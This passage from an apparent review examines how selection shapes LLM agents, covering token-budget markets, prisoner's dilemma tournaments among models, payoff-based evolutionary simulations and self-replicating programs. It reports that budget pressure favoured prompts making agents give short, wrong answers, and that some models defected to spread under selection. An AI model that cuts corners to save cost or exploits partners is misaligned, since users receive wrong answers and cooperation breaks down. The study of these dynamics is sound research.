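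When selection favoured prompts that led to short answers, it also favoured prompts that led to wrong ones. The final prompts in the token market included "You are a silent calculator" and "Do not write a single word". Those in the market with fines included instructions to work step by step and double-check calculations.

The token market most resembles a service whose work nobody verifies, because a customer who checked the answers would stop paying for wrong ones. Pilgrim and colleagues did not test a market with both fines and token charges. In such a market, at their prices, the final agents from the market with fines would lose about 373 units per round, and those from the token market would lose about 510. Selection would probably favour the more accurate agents, but the payment per answer would have to be much higher for either kind to survive.

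The experiment shows that selection by budget can produce harmful behaviour without any selfish aim, which is relevant to the dispute over evolvable AI. It did not test cooperation, because the agents could not talk, trade or harm one another. If honesty or restraint depended on long reasoning, as accuracy does, a token budget could reduce it too.

### Tournaments between models and simple strategies

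In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) applied selection to models that interact with each other. They ran seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Six of the tournaments began with 24 agents: two copies each of an OpenAI model, a Google model and ten fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat and grim trigger. Each tournament had five phases. In each phase every agent played every other, so 24 agents played 276 matches.

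Between phases of the tournament, the researchers multiplied each strategy's number of copies by the square of its score per move divided by the average score, then rounded to whole agents. This selection changed only the number of copies, while the models and their prompts stayed the same.

The expected length of a match should make a large difference. Against grim trigger, steady cooperation earns more than defection only if the probability of another round is above one half. The table shows how the more advanced pair of models performed.

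| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash: cooperative moves | Gemini 2.5 Flash: copies | GPT-4o mini: cooperative moves | GPT-4o mini: copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 2 → 2 | 88% | 2 → 3 |
| 25% | 77% | 2 → 2 | 87% | 2 → 2 |
| 75% | 2% | 2 → 16 | 96% | 2 → 0 |

When matches were very short, Gemini defected almost every time and took over two thirds of the population. The other eight survivors were copies of a version of tit-for-tat that defects on its first move. GPT-4o mini kept cooperating and was gone by the third phase. Cooperating did not hurt it in long matches, but the most successful strategy there was a program that estimated what kind of opponent it was facing. That program grew from two copies to seven.

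Payne and Alloui-Cros regard the 25 percent setting as a stable equilibrium, since none of the 12 strategies gained or lost a copy in the tournament with these models. Rounding could have produced the same result, because a strategy with two copies has to score about 12 percent above average to gain a third and more than 13 percent below average to lose one. Even the agent that moved at random kept both its copies.

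The last tournament began with four copies each of Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini, the opponent-estimating program and the random agent. Matches had a 10 percent chance of ending after each round. The tournament ended with five copies of Claude, six of Gemini, three of GPT-4o mini, six of the program and none of the random agent. All three language models cooperated in more than 92 percent of their moves. Claude was the most forgiving, cooperating 63 percent of the time after a partner had exploited it, compared with 47 percent for GPT-4o mini and 9 percent for Gemini. Forgiveness doesn't explain why GPT-4o mini lost a copy while Claude gained one. Each tournament ran only once, so differences of one or two copies could easily be due to chance.

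### Selection calculated from payoffs

Other researchers use the results of games to calculate what selection would do. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, then turned the strategies into computer code. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) applied this method to four newer models from three companies.

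Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies with each of three prompt styles. A simulation then created 12 players, each with one of these attitudes. For every match of 1,000 rounds, each player drew a random strategy from the set matching its attitude. After all the players had met, the simulation copied one of them, chosen with a probability proportional to its total payoff, and the copy replaced a player chosen at random. This procedure, called a Moran process, continued until every player had the same attitude. Zúñiga Bolívar ran it 500 times in each of 48 conditions. The models took no part after writing and coding their strategies, so selection acted only on the attitude labels.

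Copying is exact, so if payoffs made no difference, each attitude would take over with a probability equal to its starting share. This is the neutral baseline for the table, which shows how often the aggressive attitude took over when the models received the simplest prompt. The population started with either four players of each attitude or eight aggressive players out of 12. "Mistakes" means that each move had a 10 percent chance of being reversed.

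| Model | Equal start | Equal start, mistakes | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect of payoffs | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |

When agents made no mistakes, selection clearly worked against aggression. With GPT-5.4 Mini, aggressive and cooperative strategies each earned about 1.1 points per round against one another, while two cooperative strategies earned 3 each. If a population started with equal numbers of both, aggressive players would average about 1.06 points and cooperative players about 2.26, so a cooperative player would be more than twice as likely to leave a copy. Mistakes reduced this advantage by interrupting mutual cooperation.

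The style of prompt also affected the results. With an equal start and no mistakes, the cooperative attitude won most often in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, and the neutral attitude won most often in the other two. But when Claude criticised and rewrote its strategies, the aggressive ones earned 91 percent as much as the cooperative ones, up from 61 percent, and took over in 23 percent of runs, up from 2 percent. In the harshest setting, with mistakes and an aggressive majority, aggression exceeded its 67 percent baseline in three of the 12 combinations, reaching a high of 77 percent with one of Gemini 2.5 Flash's prompts.

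Zúñiga Bolívar also found large differences between companies' models. But each model coded its own strategies, so some of the differences may come from the coding or from the particular strategies each model happened to write.

A 1,000-round match with one partner is unusually favourable to cooperation. Willis, Zhao and colleagues found much worse results in large groups in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026). They had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write code for three group games, under either "collective" or "selfish" instructions. They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and instructions of users with higher payoffs. Players could see how many others had cooperated in the previous round, but not who.

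After 2,000 generations with groups of 64, only 9 to 19 percent of users had collective instructions, depending on the game, and the populations reached 4 to 23 percent of the way from the worst possible total payoff to the best. With groups of four, 18 to 56 percent of users had collective instructions, and the populations reached 57 to 91 percent of that scale.

Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups did better because some consisted entirely of collective users and outperformed the rest. Small groups also give a stronger incentive to contribute. In their public goods game, a contributor gets back 0.5 of each unit it gives in a group of four, but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. Even so, small groups did not strongly favour cooperation. The simulation occasionally reassigned users' instructions at random, which without selection would have given about half of them collective instructions.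 The share in small groups was 40 percent in the public goods game and 56 percent in a game with a shared resource.

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that selection among the same models could favour either cooperation or defection. Six models, instructed to maximise their own points, played four social dilemmas. The researchers then applied the replicator equation to the payoffs for 1,000 steps, starting from an equal mix of models. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

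| Rules | Average payoff, equal mix | Average payoff after selection |
|---|---|---|
| One-off games | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| A mediator can play on the agents' behalf | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Agents can sign contracts with side payments | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In one-off games, only GPT-4o cooperated often, and selection eliminated it. Under the other rules, selection favoured models that could use them to cooperate profitably. This fits Nowak's argument that cooperation needs a supporting mechanism. But some mechanisms worked poorly. Letting agents see a stranger's record raised the average payoff to only 0.32, or 0.23 when they could also see the stranger's past partners' records. Tewolde and colleagues could not calculate the effect of selection in these two cases.

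### Whether a token budget would favour cooperators

The studies of interacting agents under selection did not charge agents for the tokens they used to reason. If agents had to pay for tokens, the effect on cooperation would depend on which behaviour took more reasoning. Suppose a cooperative agent earns 10 units more per encounter than an exploitative one, but uses 200 more tokens to check its partner's record and work out a fair deal. Selection would favour the cooperative agent only if each token cost less than 0.05 units. If the exploitative agent used the extra 200 tokens instead, to plan attacks and guard against retaliation, a price of 0.05 units per token would double the cooperative agent's advantage to 20 units.

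Token prices could also lead selection to favor agents that help everyone, because they save the tokens that other cooperators spend checking a partner's record. Defectors could then spread, as they do when unconditional cooperators replace grim-trigger players, who cooperate until a partner defects and then never cooperate with that partner again.

*CoopEval* tested Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. In the equal mix of models, the two versions averaged 0.63 and 0.65 in repeated games, 0.87 and 0.85 with a mediator, and 1.06 and 1.14 with contracts. Reasoning made little difference, so if the agents had been charged for tokens, the version without it would probably have done better. These games were simple, however, and reasoning might help more in a harder negotiation.

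No experiment in the table below combines interaction, token prices and selection.

| Experiment | Agents affect one another | Agents pay for tokens | What selection acts on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vallinder and Hughes | Yes | No | Agents, between generations |
| Pilgrim and colleagues | No | Yes, in one market | Prompts, as agents go bankrupt |
| Payne and Alloui-Cros | Yes | No | Numbers of copies, between phases |
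| Zúñiga Bolívar | Yes, through coded strategies | No | Attitudes, in a later simulation |
| Willis and colleagues | Yes, through coded strategies | No | Models and instructions, in a later simulation |
| Tewolde and colleagues | Yes | No | Models, calculated from payoffs |
| *The Energy Society* | Yes | Yes | Nothing |

The closest test uses much simpler agents. In *Tapes Together Strong*, Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026) filled a simulated world with 16,384 short programs of random machine code. Programs meet in pairs and can reproduce only by overwriting their partner's code with their own. Each program receives 24 units of energy per round and uses one unit for each instruction it runs. The program with more energy in a pair runs faster. A program can also steal energy from its partner, but a fifth of what it takes is lost.

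Programs that copied themselves soon emerged, and stealing remained uncommon even when programs met at random. In tests that made stealing easier to evolve, thieves made up about 20 percent of the population on average, and reducing the energy lost in theft did not consistently raise that share. Jha and colleagues count programs that don't steal as cooperative, even though these programs still overwrite their partners.

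In a further experiment, programs could earn energy by solving sums. A joint problem took more instructions than a solo one but rewarded both partners. If both partners solved the joint problem, each earned six times the basic energy supply. If both solved solo problems, each earned five times. If only one solved the joint problem, it earned twice the basic supply and the solo solver earned seven times, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Programs nevertheless evolved to solve mainly the joint problem. So, at least among these programs, cooperation can spread even when it takes more computation and computation uses up energy. Every instruction used one unit of energy throughout, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with more or less energy per instruction.

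Jha and colleagues also built a simpler model to find out why stealing stayed rare. Defectors took over when reproduction depended on the energy agents had after an encounter, because they could use what they had just gained to make copies. With the same payoffs, cooperators took over when reproduction depended on the energy agents had before the encounter. An agent that rents a server for a copy as soon as its balance is high enough, as in the *Self-Sovereign Agent* design, is closer to the case in which defectors won.
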